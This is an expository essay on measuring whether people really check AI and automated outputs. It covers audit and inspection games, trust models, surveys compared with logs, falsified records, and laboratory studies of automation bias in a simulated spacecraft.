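Unlike this user, others direct their attention poorly. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more for hard and unpredictable tasks, even when it was less accurate on them, and checked less under time pressure and mental load. If a user checks 30% of all outputs but only 10% of the wrong ones, a confirmation reduces the probability of error only from 5% to 4.6%.

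Errors that mislead both the user and the system are harder to deal with, because more checking does not remove them. Suppose 3% of outputs contain ordinary errors, which a check reveals 90% of the time, and another 2% contain errors that a check never reveals. An error shared by lidar and the inertial unit is of the second kind if the pilot compares only their markers. Even if the pilot checks every output, 2.4% of the confirmed ones are wrong. If a second, equally careful person repeats the same comparison, 2.1% are still wrong.

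### The claim "I checked"

Since an answer reveals so little, a system might ask the user directly whether they made the check. A truthful user would reveal v, but typing "I checked" takes no more effort when it is false than when it is true. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. The system can use it to distinguish users who checked from users who didn't only if something makes the false claim harder or riskier to make.

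An audit can do that. Suppose the company investigates a share a of these claims, can tell whether the check took place, and imposes a penalty P for a false one. A user who skips the check saves its cost c and risks an average penalty of a × P. Skipping therefore pays when

c > a × P

If a check costs the user $2 and the penalty is $50, a user who considers only these amounts will skip checks when the company audits 1% of claims, because the expected penalty is 50 cents. Checking becomes cheaper once the audit rate exceeds 4%; at 5%, for example, the expected penalty is $2.50.

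The same calculation applies to ticket inspection on public transport. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses the Munich network, where a passenger either pays the fare or risks a fine. In equilibrium the probability of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average. The actual figures for Munich roughly matched this, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas under the model they should cover all of it. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before an inspection began, so their real probability of being inspected was lower than the official one. A user who learns to predict audits has the same advantage.

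The audit also has to reveal whether the user checked. If it only shows whether the confirmed output was correct, the company can penalise a user who skipped the check only when the output is wrong, and it will also penalise some users who checked and missed the error. A user then gains by skipping when c > a × f × d × P. With an audit rate of 5%, an error rate of 5% and d at 0.9, the penalty has to exceed $889, which is more than the $500 that the error costs. With an audit that reveals the check itself, the penalty only has to exceed $40.

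The penalty needed rises as the system becomes more accurate, and at an error rate of 0.5% it would have to be nearly $8,900. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which people can correct an AI's output or submit it unread. It starts from a result by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping people's effort up can rise rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

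Economists treat such cases as moral hazard, in which one person's hidden effort affects another's results. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives the exact condition under which imperfect information about someone's actions improves on a contract that depends only on results. Holmstrom notes that employers rely on imperfect evidence of effort because observing actions fully is usually impossible or too expensive. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain or loss. A risk-neutral clerk who had to pay $500 for every accepted error would check whenever it was worthwhile, without any audits. Few clerks would accept those terms, and somebody would still have to find the errors.

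An audit based on evidence of effort exposes a skipped check with probability k and wrongly accuses someone who checked with probability m. Skipping is then worthwhile when c > a × (k − m) × P. An audit based on taps on the map might expose 90% of skipped checks but also accuse 40% of the pilots who checked, including the one who had been watching the river. With a 5% audit rate and a $50 penalty, the difference in expected penalties is $1.25, less than the $2 cost of a check, so the audit would fail to deter skipping and would also punish pilots who had checked.

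### Who audits the auditor

So far *a* has been fixed, but auditors also respond to incentives. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may prefer to break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) lists arms control, tax and the auditing of accounts among the uses of these games. As with the coffee robot, full compliance would remove the reason to inspect.

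For this reason, larger penalties may not reduce misconduct. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this logic to two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. In the mixed equilibrium of their basic game, the audit rate equals the gain from misconduct divided by the gap between the reward for compliance and the punishment. The rate of misconduct depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Suppose the company audits its users, each audit costs it $5, and discovering a false claim earns it $20. Users will then skip a quarter of their checks, because at that rate an audit earns on average exactly what it costs. Raising the penalty from $50 to $200 leaves this rate unchanged and reduces the audit rate from 4% to 1%. (In the Munich game, a higher fine does reduce dodging, because the transport network keeps the fine and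 so has more to gain from inspecting.) Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium is not stable in general, so the two sides may keep adjusting to each other without settling there.

The auditor can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. The supervisor who inspects slightly more than 43% of the coffee robot's plans is a leader in this sense. Software suits this role because it can select confirmations at random at a fixed rate and will keep doing so even if the last hundred audits found nothing.

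A fixed number of audits is riskier than a fixed rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, while the other side can count them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side complies as long as visits remain. After the last visit, it can break the rules in every remaining period. Similarly, if a company audits exactly three confirmations per shift and tells the pilot each time, the pilot can stop checking after the third audit without being caught.

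### Honest mistakes

The audit condition describes someone who knows that they skipped the check and weighs what they save against the risk of a penalty. The pilots who say "set" without looking at the flaps, but sincerely believe that they looked, do not make this comparison because they do not think they are risking a penalty. Doubling the penalty might make them more careful in general, but the inequality does not predict by how much. The pilot who compares GPS with the wrong bridge has already made the full effort of a check, so the threat of a penalty does not help.

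Avenhaus reports that including passengers who own a monthly pass but have left it at home does not significantly change the results of the ticket game. This is reassuring for a transport network setting an inspection rate, but a company trying to improve checking has more reason to distinguish users who forget to check from those who deliberately skip a check, because the remedies differ.

Penalties can also discourage corrections. Suppose a pilot confirms a reading and realises a minute later that they never looked. If the company punishes every false statement it learns of, admitting the mistake brings a certain penalty of P, whereas staying silent brings an average penalty of a × P. At an audit rate of 4%, the penalty for admitting it is 25 times the average penalty for silence. Unless the company exempts people who report their own slips, it would lose a correction that would have taken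 it no effort to get.

Audits can help measure honest mistakes even where they do not deter them. If a company audits 400 randomly chosen claims and finds that no check was made for 40 of them, about 10% of all claims are false, whatever the reasons. Varying the audit rate may help identify those reasons. When the company raises the rate from 1% to 5% and announces it, people who were skipping checks to save effort have a reason to start checking, while people who wrongly believe that they checked do not. False claims that persist are then more likely to be mistakes, although some may come from users who skip checks and do not believe the announcement.

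### Models that predict trust

Another approach is to model the user's state of mind and update the model after each interaction. Any such model has to treat some things as observed to estimate the rest. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat the robot's successes and failures as observed, along with people's occasional reports of their trust. They represent a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A success adds an amount wˢ to α, a failure adds wᶠ to β, and the predicted trust is α / (α + β).

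A person who starts with α at 80 and β at 20 has a trust level of 0.80. With the gains Guo and Yang use in one illustration, wˢ = 20 and wᶠ = 50, one success would raise trust to 0.83, and one failure would lower it to 0.53. After a long run with a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, trust settles at about 0.78. Under this model, then, a person who has seen everything can still report trust below the robot's success rate.

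Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and reported their trust after each one. They gave the model each person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that, and it predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. One of them, OPTIMo, treats trust as hidden and normally infers it partly from people's actions, such as taking over from the robot. Guo and Yang removed the part that uses these actions to give all three models the same data, so the comparison does not show how well the full version of OPTIMo performs.

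Their model assumes that the robot's success or failure is known immediately after each task, which isn't true when the only evidence is a confirmation. A designer could record each confirmation as a success and each rejection as a failure, but the record would depend on users' checking, which is what the designer wants to learn about. With f at 5%, v at 0.3 and d at 0.9, the system would appear to fail 1.35% of the time. With the same gains, predicted trust would settle at 0.97 instead of 0.88.

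The higher prediction might even be accurate. The user has not noticed the other errors either, so their trust may well grow as if those errors had never happened. If greater trust leads the user to check less, they will notice still fewer errors. A model could track this person's rising trust closely without any sign that the trust was unjustified.

Trust also responds to things other than the system's performance. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with a recommendation from an automated aid. After each trial, participants learned whether their final answer was correct. When the aid was wrong, their trust fell further if their final answer was also wrong. When the aid was right, their trust rose more if their first answer had been wrong. The researchers could see this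 because they recorded a first answer before showing the recommendation, which is missing when a user only confirms outputs.

Even a perfect estimate of trust would leave v unknown, because Guo and Yang's model doesn't represent checking, and pilots with the same level of trust may check at very different rates. A designer could add v to the model as a hidden quantity, with a starting guess about its likely values. The model would then produce an estimate of v, but if answers were its only data, collecting more of them would never correct a bad guess about how to divide 1.35% among f, v and d. Two designers who started with different guesses could predict future answers equally well and never resolve their disagreement about whether pilots were checking.

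## Surveys and signed records compared with independent evidence

The simplest way to find out why a pilot pressed "agree" is to ask the pilot. Researchers do this with questionnaires and interviews, and employers do something similar when they require a signature for each check. But the pilots who say "set" without looking at the flaps would sincerely tell a researcher that they had looked. Such statements vary in usefulness with the exact question, how soon after the event it is asked, and what the person could lose by answering honestly.

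### What trust questionnaires measure

Many researchers ask users about their trust in a system rather than about their checking. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty ways of measuring trust in published experiments. Sixteen rely on people's own reports, and the rest observe behaviour or record physical signals. The most common method was a scale the researchers had made up themselves, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. The most widely used published questionnaire, a 12-item checklist from 2000, covers the system's reliability and integrity, and whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. In another, people estimate how much of the time a robot will behave in certain ways.

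Kohn and colleagues argue that these questions measure different parts of a process. They use Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust within organisations, in which a person first judges how able and well-intentioned the other party is. That judgement, combined with the person's general readiness to trust, leads to trust, which is a willingness to rely on the other party. Whether the person then relies on them also depends on how much risk the person sees. A question about the system's accuracy therefore measures a judgement that comes before trust, and a log of reliance measures behaviour that comes after it. A pilot might trust the software equally over a river and between towers, yet override it between towers because a mistake there would be more dangerous.

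A person's confidence in their own skill matters too. In Lee and Moray's 1994 questionnaire, people report how much they trust a machine and how confident they are of doing the job by hand. The theory is that people rely on the machine when their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

Even when people answer honestly, the trust they state can also differ from the trust they show in their actions, because a questionnaire gives them time to think. A driver may say that an automated car would cope if another vehicle cut in, then grab the wheel when it happens. Another may doubt the car but react too late to intervene.

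Even an honest rating may not show whether the trust is appropriate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug. Before learning whether the answer was correct, participants trusted correct answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. After the researchers told them, the difference grew to 1.94. The participants had no task that required them to check the answer, so they might have caught more errors if they had needed it. But if an airline collected ratings like these before anyone had checked the outputs, the ratings would hardly distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

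### What AI users say about checking

Surveys that ask AI users about checking produce very different figures. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, also ran a survey in May 2025 through the polling company YouGov. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, recruited AI users in Kenya and Nigeria through social media advertisements and professional networks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite two other surveys, one by the accounting firm KPMG with the University of Melbourne and one by EY, another accounting firm.

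| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly | People who verify answers some of the time, but not always | 94.7% |
| Oyemike and colleagues | 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria | People who cross-check answers with any external source | 84.6% |
| EY, cited by Ryser and colleagues | AI users | People who regularly verify AI content | Under a third |
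| KPMG and Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues | Employees | People who rely on AI output without verifying it | 66% |

These figures do not necessarily conflict. Someone who checks medical answers on Google but never checks recipes could truthfully say that they verify answers some of the time, use Google to cross-check them, and rely on AI output without verifying it. They might be unsure whether they verify "regularly".

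The highest figure also comes from the broadest wording. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps to verify an answer, on a scale from "never" to "always". The steps included searching online, talking to a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Only 39 respondents said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The other 94.7% would apparently include someone who rarely discussed an answer with a friend and did nothing else. Asking the chatbot how confident it is is also a weak check, because it gives the user no independent information about the answer.

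The same respondents were less emphatic about their habits in general. On average, they leaned slightly towards agreeing both that they often double-checked AI answers (3.41 on a five-point scale of agreement) and that they did not fact-check answers unless something seemed obviously false (3.12).

Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named an external source as a checker, however seldom they used it. The non-checkers were those who said only that they found the AI's answers satisfactory, plus three people who left the question blank. The respondents were mostly young and highly educated. Among those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Among those who complained of slow or weak internet connections, 80.7% said they checked, compared with 87.2% of the others. That second difference could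 easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if a poor connection makes checking harder.

The four figures in the table count people, so none of them estimates v, the probability that a user checks a given output. If every user checked one answer in twenty, 100% of users could truthfully say in a survey that they check, although v would be only 5%. If 5% of outputs were wrong and a check had a 90% chance of revealing an error, a confirmation from one of these users would reduce the probability of error only from 5% to 4.8%.

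Interviews give more detail about what people mean by checking. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews with people who had registered for its courses on using AI. Of the 129 people who started an interview, 94 finished it. A program powered by Claude conducted the interviews, asking people to describe recent work and how they had checked the results. About half (51%) described checking Claude's output against something external, such as source documents, their own data, another person or another AI. Fewer described reading the output through without comparing it to anything else.

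The share of participants who usually make such a check could be lower or higher than the 51% who described one. Some may have checked without mentioning it, while others may have described the one time they were careful. The participants were volunteers, mostly daily users, and talking to Anthropic's own AI about checking its work may have encouraged some of them to sound careful. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among users in general. Unlike Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, the interviews could cover checks that people made outside the chat, but only by relying on what they said.

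The interviews are more informative about why checking fails. Sixty-two participants named an obstacle, and the most common was not knowing the subject well enough to judge the answer. Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. People who don't know the subject may find few errors when they check, so urging them to check more often would not help much. Eighteen participants described an error they had missed, and half of them said it had changed how they worked. But people can describe only the missed errors they later discovered, and Anthropic warns that dramatic failures are easier to remember than minor ones.

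The survey by Ryser and colleagues had the same limitation. They asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by AI models. Of those who used AI, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations and 14% were unsure. One unsure respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

The questionnaire also lowered some people's trust as they answered it. It showed an example of a hallucination, and at least two of the people who reported a significant loss of trust seem to have lost it when they saw the example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Surveying a company's staff about checking might likewise make them more careful for a week or two, and the company would be wrong to treat their answers as a record of the previous month.

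### Reports compared with logs

A log of what people opened can show whether their reports are accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) collected both in an experiment with 192 American adults, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI-written answers, four of which were wrong. They could follow links supplied with the answers or use a Google search panel built into the page. After each question they ticked whether they had based their final answer on the AI's answer, the linked sources, their own internet search or any combination of these. The software recorded their clicks and searches.

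The experiment compared four displays. One gave no information about the AI's uncertainty, one gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one shaded individual words, and one showed a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. People who saw the diagram said they relied on the AI for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The logs were consistent with these reports, as link clicks fell from 55.7% to 31.8% and searches from 34.2% to 24.7%.

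So the participants' reports would have led a designer to conclude correctly that the diagram made people rely more on the AI and look elsewhere less. Twelve people who saw the diagram also gave reasons for not verifying the answers, compared with five who saw the single score and four who saw the shaded words. Honest and accurate reporting was easy in this study because the question came immediately after each answer and named the possible sources, and people had little reason to hide that they had skipped a check.

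The reports were less accurate about how much people searched. Participants who saw no uncertainty information reported searching for 48.3% of questions when the AI was right and 57.0% when it was wrong, or about 53% overall. The log shows searches for only 34.2%, so at least roughly a third of the reported searches do not appear in it. Villavicencio and colleagues do not discuss this difference. Some people may have searched in another browser window, which the page's log would probably not record. Others may have counted reading a linked page as a search, or exaggerated. Under-reporting might have been less surprising, since people who searched but found nothing useful had no reason to tick the box.

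Reported and logged use of links were closer, at about 51% and 56%. The paper describes the logged figures as shares of questions, but its margin of error for link clicks extends above 100%, which is impossible for a share. The logged figures may instead be averages that count several clicks on the same question. If so, people searched on even fewer than 34.2% of questions, and the similarity between the two figures for links may be partly a coincidence.

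Matching totals would not prove that individual reports were true. Suppose that users report checking 60 of 100 outputs and a reliable log also shows 60 checks. The reports and the log might refer to the same 60 outputs, or they might have only 20 in common, in which case 40 of the reports are false. A researcher has to compare each report with the log for that output to find out which reports are true.

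Such a comparison makes it possible to correct reports elsewhere. Let t be the probability that someone who checked says so, and h the probability that someone who did not check says that they did. Then

reported checking rate = v × t + (1 − v) × h

and therefore

v = (reported checking rate − h) / (t − h)

Suppose a company has logs for a sample of outputs and learns from them that staff claim to have checked 95% of the outputs they did check (t) and 40% of those they did not (h). If staff elsewhere say they check 56.5% of outputs, the formula gives an actual checking rate (v) of 30%, which means only about half of the claimed checks took place. If h were as high as t, people would claim a check equally often whether or not they had made one, and v could not be estimated from their reports.

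The correction works only if people in the logged sample answer as honestly as everyone else. Staff who know a log exists may be more careful about what they claim. If that reduced h to 20% in the sample but left it at 40% elsewhere, the company would estimate v at about 49% instead of 30%. It could avoid this error by comparing reports with logs it already keeps for another purpose, although staff would have good reason to object if they had not agreed to that use.

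People can also truthfully report a check that was poor. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants described "carefully verifying information through web search" and being very confident, but got half of the answers right, the average expected from guessing. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of 23 people at a German university campus, compared people's belief that AI-assisted solutions were correct with how often they were. The largest gap was 80.8 percentage points, but with so few participants, its size is weak evidence about other users.

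### Signed readings and double-checks

A signed record is more specific than a survey answer, since it usually refers to one check at a stated time, but it can still be false. In Information Notice 92-30, issued in 1992, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned nuclear plants about falsified records after independent records showed that staff had logged readings they had not taken.

In an invented example, an operator has to visit a pump room every four hours, read the oil pressure from a gauge and write it down. The log for one day contains six signed readings of about 40 units, but the card reader on the door recorded only two visits. If the card reader's record is complete and the gauge cannot be read from outside the room, at least four of the readings did not come from the gauge at the time stated.

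The logged values would not necessarily show that the operator had invented them. An operator who invents a reading is likely to copy the previous one with a small change, which will be close to the truth if the pressure is steady. A second sensor that records the pressure automatically would help only if the pressure changed. If it fell to 31 during the night while the operator continued to write 40, the log would be wrong as well as unsupported. Without such a change, an operator who had not entered the room all night would pass the comparison. The door record is therefore better evidence of whether the operator made the visits, while the second sensor is better evidence of whether the log can be used to judge the pump's condition.

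Neither record proves what the operator did. A colleague may have held the door open, or read the gauge and passed on the figure by radio. The door's clock may be wrong. An operator who did enter the room may have walked past the gauge. Investigators would need to rule out these possibilities before accusing anyone, especially if only one visit is missing from the door record. A repeated mismatch is stronger evidence. If the door record matches the log on day shifts but repeatedly fails to match it when one person works at night, a faulty clock is an unlikely reason.

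Two signatures on a record also don't show whether the two checks were independent. Suppose a hospital requires two nurses to check the dose of a drug. They might each calculate it from the prescription without seeing the other's result. Or the first nurse might say, "I make it five millilitres, do you agree?" and the second might look at the syringe. Both procedures can end with the same two signatures, and both nurses may honestly believe they double-checked the dose. But only the first procedure gives the second nurse a fair chance of catching an error in the calculation. An observer in the room could tell the procedures apart, and so could software that prompted each nurse to enter a result before displaying the other's.

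### Why people misreport

Misreports have several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. None of these studies tested all of the remedies below against each other, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect, inferred from how the errors arise.

Some people misremember how often they checked AI answers. A question about the past month requires them to recall dozens of forgettable events, so they may answer from their general idea of themselves as careful or careless. A question about one output, asked immediately, leaves them much less to reconstruct. Villavicencio and colleagues used such a question, and their participants' reports moved in the same direction as the logs. But asking promptly isn't enough when people see what they expect to see. The pilots who say "set" already answer within seconds. A checklist could instead ask for something they can learn only by looking,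 such as the flap angle on the gauge, although this works poorly if the angle is always the same.

Others have a different idea of what checking means. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed thought that when a chatbot said it was very confident, it had already double-checked its answer, so she saw no need to do so herself. Other interviewees took "85% confident" to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. Such users could sincerely confirm that "the answer has been checked" and still badly mislead the company. Penalties would not help, as with other honest mistakes. The remedy is to ask about a specific comparison. "Did you open the source and find this figure in it?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Did you verify the answer?"

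People who remember what they did may still misreport it to look diligent. They may answer "sometimes" in a survey when the truth is "rarely", or tick a box for a quick glance that they would not defend as a check. Anonymous surveys reduce the reason to do this, as do answer choices that treat skipping a check as normal. A workplace record often needs a name, but it can still include an option such as "not checked, no time". Staff will use that option only if it does not count against them, so managers who want honest answers have to use them to adjust workloads, not to rank employees. The company also has to accept that its recorded rate of checking will probably fall when it introduces the option, even if nobody checks less.

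A clearer question will not stop deliberate falsification, because an operator who invents readings from a chair in the control room already knows they are false. Independent records and random audits can deter it if the expected penalty outweighs the effort saved. Before raising penalties, the plant should find out whether the operator could have completed the work. If the rounds take 90 minutes and the schedule allows 60, every operator has to leave some readings blank, fall behind or invent them. If the plant punishes blanks and late rounds, operators who would have preferred to take real readings will invent them.

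An organisation that has an independent record can investigate which cause matters most by dividing staff at random into groups and changing one thing for each. It could ask one group immediately after the task, give another a precise definition of a check, and allow a third to answer "not checked" without consequences. If false claims decrease only in the group with the precise definition, most of them probably came from a misunderstanding. If they persist in all three groups, raising the audit rate would help show whether they are deliberate. The groups would have to be large, because false claims may be uncommon and several causes can affect the same person. For example, an operator might invent a reading on a busy night, find that nothing happens, and within a few months sincerely believe that a glance through the door counts as a proper round.

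## Laboratory experiments that record what people open and look at

In a laboratory, experimenters can cover a gauge and count how often someone lifts the cover, whereas a door record shows only that an operator entered the pump room. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used this idea in a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft, measuring how much people checked an automated aid. Some people opened every reading they needed and still confirmed a diagnosis that those readings contradicted.

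### Hidden readings and a list of what to open

The simulation runs the life-support system of a small space capsule, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits automatically. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the aid names a cause. The participant can accept this diagnosis and order the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds, or work out the cause from the readings. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays red.

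Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds. The software logs every click. Participants also have to write down the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, so checking a diagnosis takes time away from those tasks.

To have a standard for judging the log of clicks, the researchers worked out in advance which readings someone would need to confirm each diagnosis and rule out the alternatives. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version in which the simplest faults need two readings and more complicated ones need three or four. The most complicated need two readings and two interventions, in which the participant changes something in the system and watches the effect. Only what the participant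 does between the alarm and the first repair order counts. Someone who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. Like Moray and Inagaki's ideal observer, the list provides a standard for judging how well someone checks, but it applies to one decision at a time.

This score estimates v, the probability that a user checks an output, much more closely than a record of confirmations does. When the aid finally gives a wrong diagnosis, the researchers also learn something about d, the probability that a check reveals an error, because they know what each participant opened before accepting or rejecting the diagnosis.

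Averages can still mislead, because two participants with the same average score of 60% may have checked differently. The first may have checked six diagnoses in ten completely and the other four not at all, while the second may have opened three readings out of five for every diagnosis. If only complete checks count, v is 60% for the first participant and zero for the second, although three readings out of five will often be enough to expose an error.

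### How much people opened

In an early experiment, the Berlin group tested whether people check more after seeing the aid fail. All 24 participants heard that the aid could be wrong, but only some received wrong diagnoses during training. These participants checked more thoroughly afterwards. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, which would be five people, later followed a wrong diagnosis. Those five had generally been checking less than the others.

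A follow-up, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid does not announce a fault. About half of the 23 engineering students experienced two such failures during training. In the main session, these students opened about 19 readings a minute when no alarm was on, compared with 14 for the rest. The first time the aid missed a fault in that session, 18% of them overlooked it, compared with 80% of the students who had only been told that failures might occur.

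But the experience did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity, because a failed alarm lowered their trust in the alarms but not in the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also found no link between how much a student looked around in quiet periods and how thoroughly they checked diagnoses, so measuring the first would reveal little about the second.

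Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of recommended actions, and the third would act on its diagnosis once the participant confirmed it. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one. While the aid was right, participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and the type of aid made no clear difference overall.

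The 93.5% looks far better than the 60% in the follow-up, but the two figures use different lists. Bahner and colleagues counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, whereas the 93.5% covers only those that were strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues kept both counts and found that, as the session went on, participants kept opening the necessary readings and opened fewer of those that were useful but not needed. The same behavior would therefore look like growing carelessness on the longer list and like learning to check efficiently on the shorter one.

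Participants checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complicated. On the most complicated faults, participants whose aid could carry out the whole repair skipped more steps than the others. Most of them still opened the necessary readings but left out the interventions, which took the most time. We would expect this from people who weigh the effort a check takes, but it does not show that they weighed it correctly.

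In another experiment with the same simulation, students checked the aid more thoroughly when they were tired, which the researchers did not expect. The 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, so half of the students received it by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who received it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

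The tired students seem to have compensated by taking more care, which slowed their reactions in a side task. A system that used drowsiness to detect poor checking would therefore have given wrong results for these students. But they were young, well trained and not very busy, and a worker on a fifth consecutive night shift might behave differently.

### People who opened everything and still agreed

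In these experiments, the researchers could check afterwards what people had opened just before accepting a wrong diagnosis. The table also includes the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which had 88 participants.

| Experiment | Participants who received a wrong diagnosis | Readings opened while the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
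|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% of relevant readings | 17 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% of necessary readings | 18 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 92.0% or 97.4% of necessary readings, depending on the group | 11 | 5 |
| Sleep-loss experiment | 32 | 92% by day and 97% at night, of necessary readings | 8 | Not reported |

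In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who made the mistake had done everything the list required, so an employer who audited their clicks would have passed them.

These participants had the skill to see the error, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly from the same readings. Having the wrong answer on the screen made the readings less useful to participants who had opened all of them.

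The results also put an upper limit on d, the chance that a complete check catches an error. Twenty-four of the 42 participants rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it after opening every necessary reading. Even if all 24 had also opened every necessary reading, a complete check would have caught the error only 69% of the time (24 of 35). At that rate, a confirmation from someone who always opens everything leaves 31% of the original odds of error. An engineer who assumed that a complete check catches 90% of errors would expect it to leave 10%. In the second experiment, 77 people rejected the wrong diagnosis and five accepted it after opening everything, which raises the limit to 94%. Half of those participants had already seen the aid fail once, which may explain part of the difference.

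People's checking during ordinary work sometimes predicted who would later follow a wrong diagnosis. Students in the follow-up who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. The sleep-loss experiment found a similar but smaller difference among students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, 94.9% against 75.5%. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who followed the wrong diagnosis and people who caught it did not differ clearly in how many necessary readings they opened before deciding. This measure is less useful for distinguishing people when nearly all of them open nearly every reading.

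### Looking without noticing

One of Skitka's explanations for commission errors is that people read the instruments but believe the aid instead. This could account for the 11 participants who opened everything, but Manzey and colleagues found a reason to doubt it in the timing of the clicks. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as expected if they had noticed something odd. Those who followed the diagnosis kept to their usual pace, though noticing a contradiction and deciding to believe the aid anyway should take at least a little extra time.

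The researchers suspected that these participants had looked at the readings without noticing what they showed. People can miss an object in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. These participants had learned in training that they should cross-check the aid, and they may have kept opening the readings out of habit after they stopped thinking about what the readings meant.

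The second experiment tested this directly. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical ones related to each other. Eleven of the 88 participants had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed, and five had. Of those five, only one could correctly report the contradicting readings, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings compared. By contrast, only four of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. (A conference paper by Reichenbach,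 Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, reports on the same 88 people and adds no separate evidence.)

The evidence for looking without noticing is suggestive, but it comes from very few people. Faulty memory could also explain it, because the questions came after the decision, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct the readings to agree with it. The three who remembered a standard flow may have misread the number, forgotten it, or read it correctly for a second before their expectation replaced it. The people who rejected the diagnosis had an easier memory test, since a number that exposes an error is easier to remember than one that seems routine.

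Under all of these explanations, a log entry showing that a user opened a reading does not prove that the user compared it with the diagnosis. The remedies differ, though. Making the readings easier to open would not help people who already open them all. Asking participants to type in the nitrogen flow before confirming, like the flap angle on a checklist, might have helped the three who thought it was normal. The participant who knew that the readings contradicted the aid would still have agreed with it after typing the right number.

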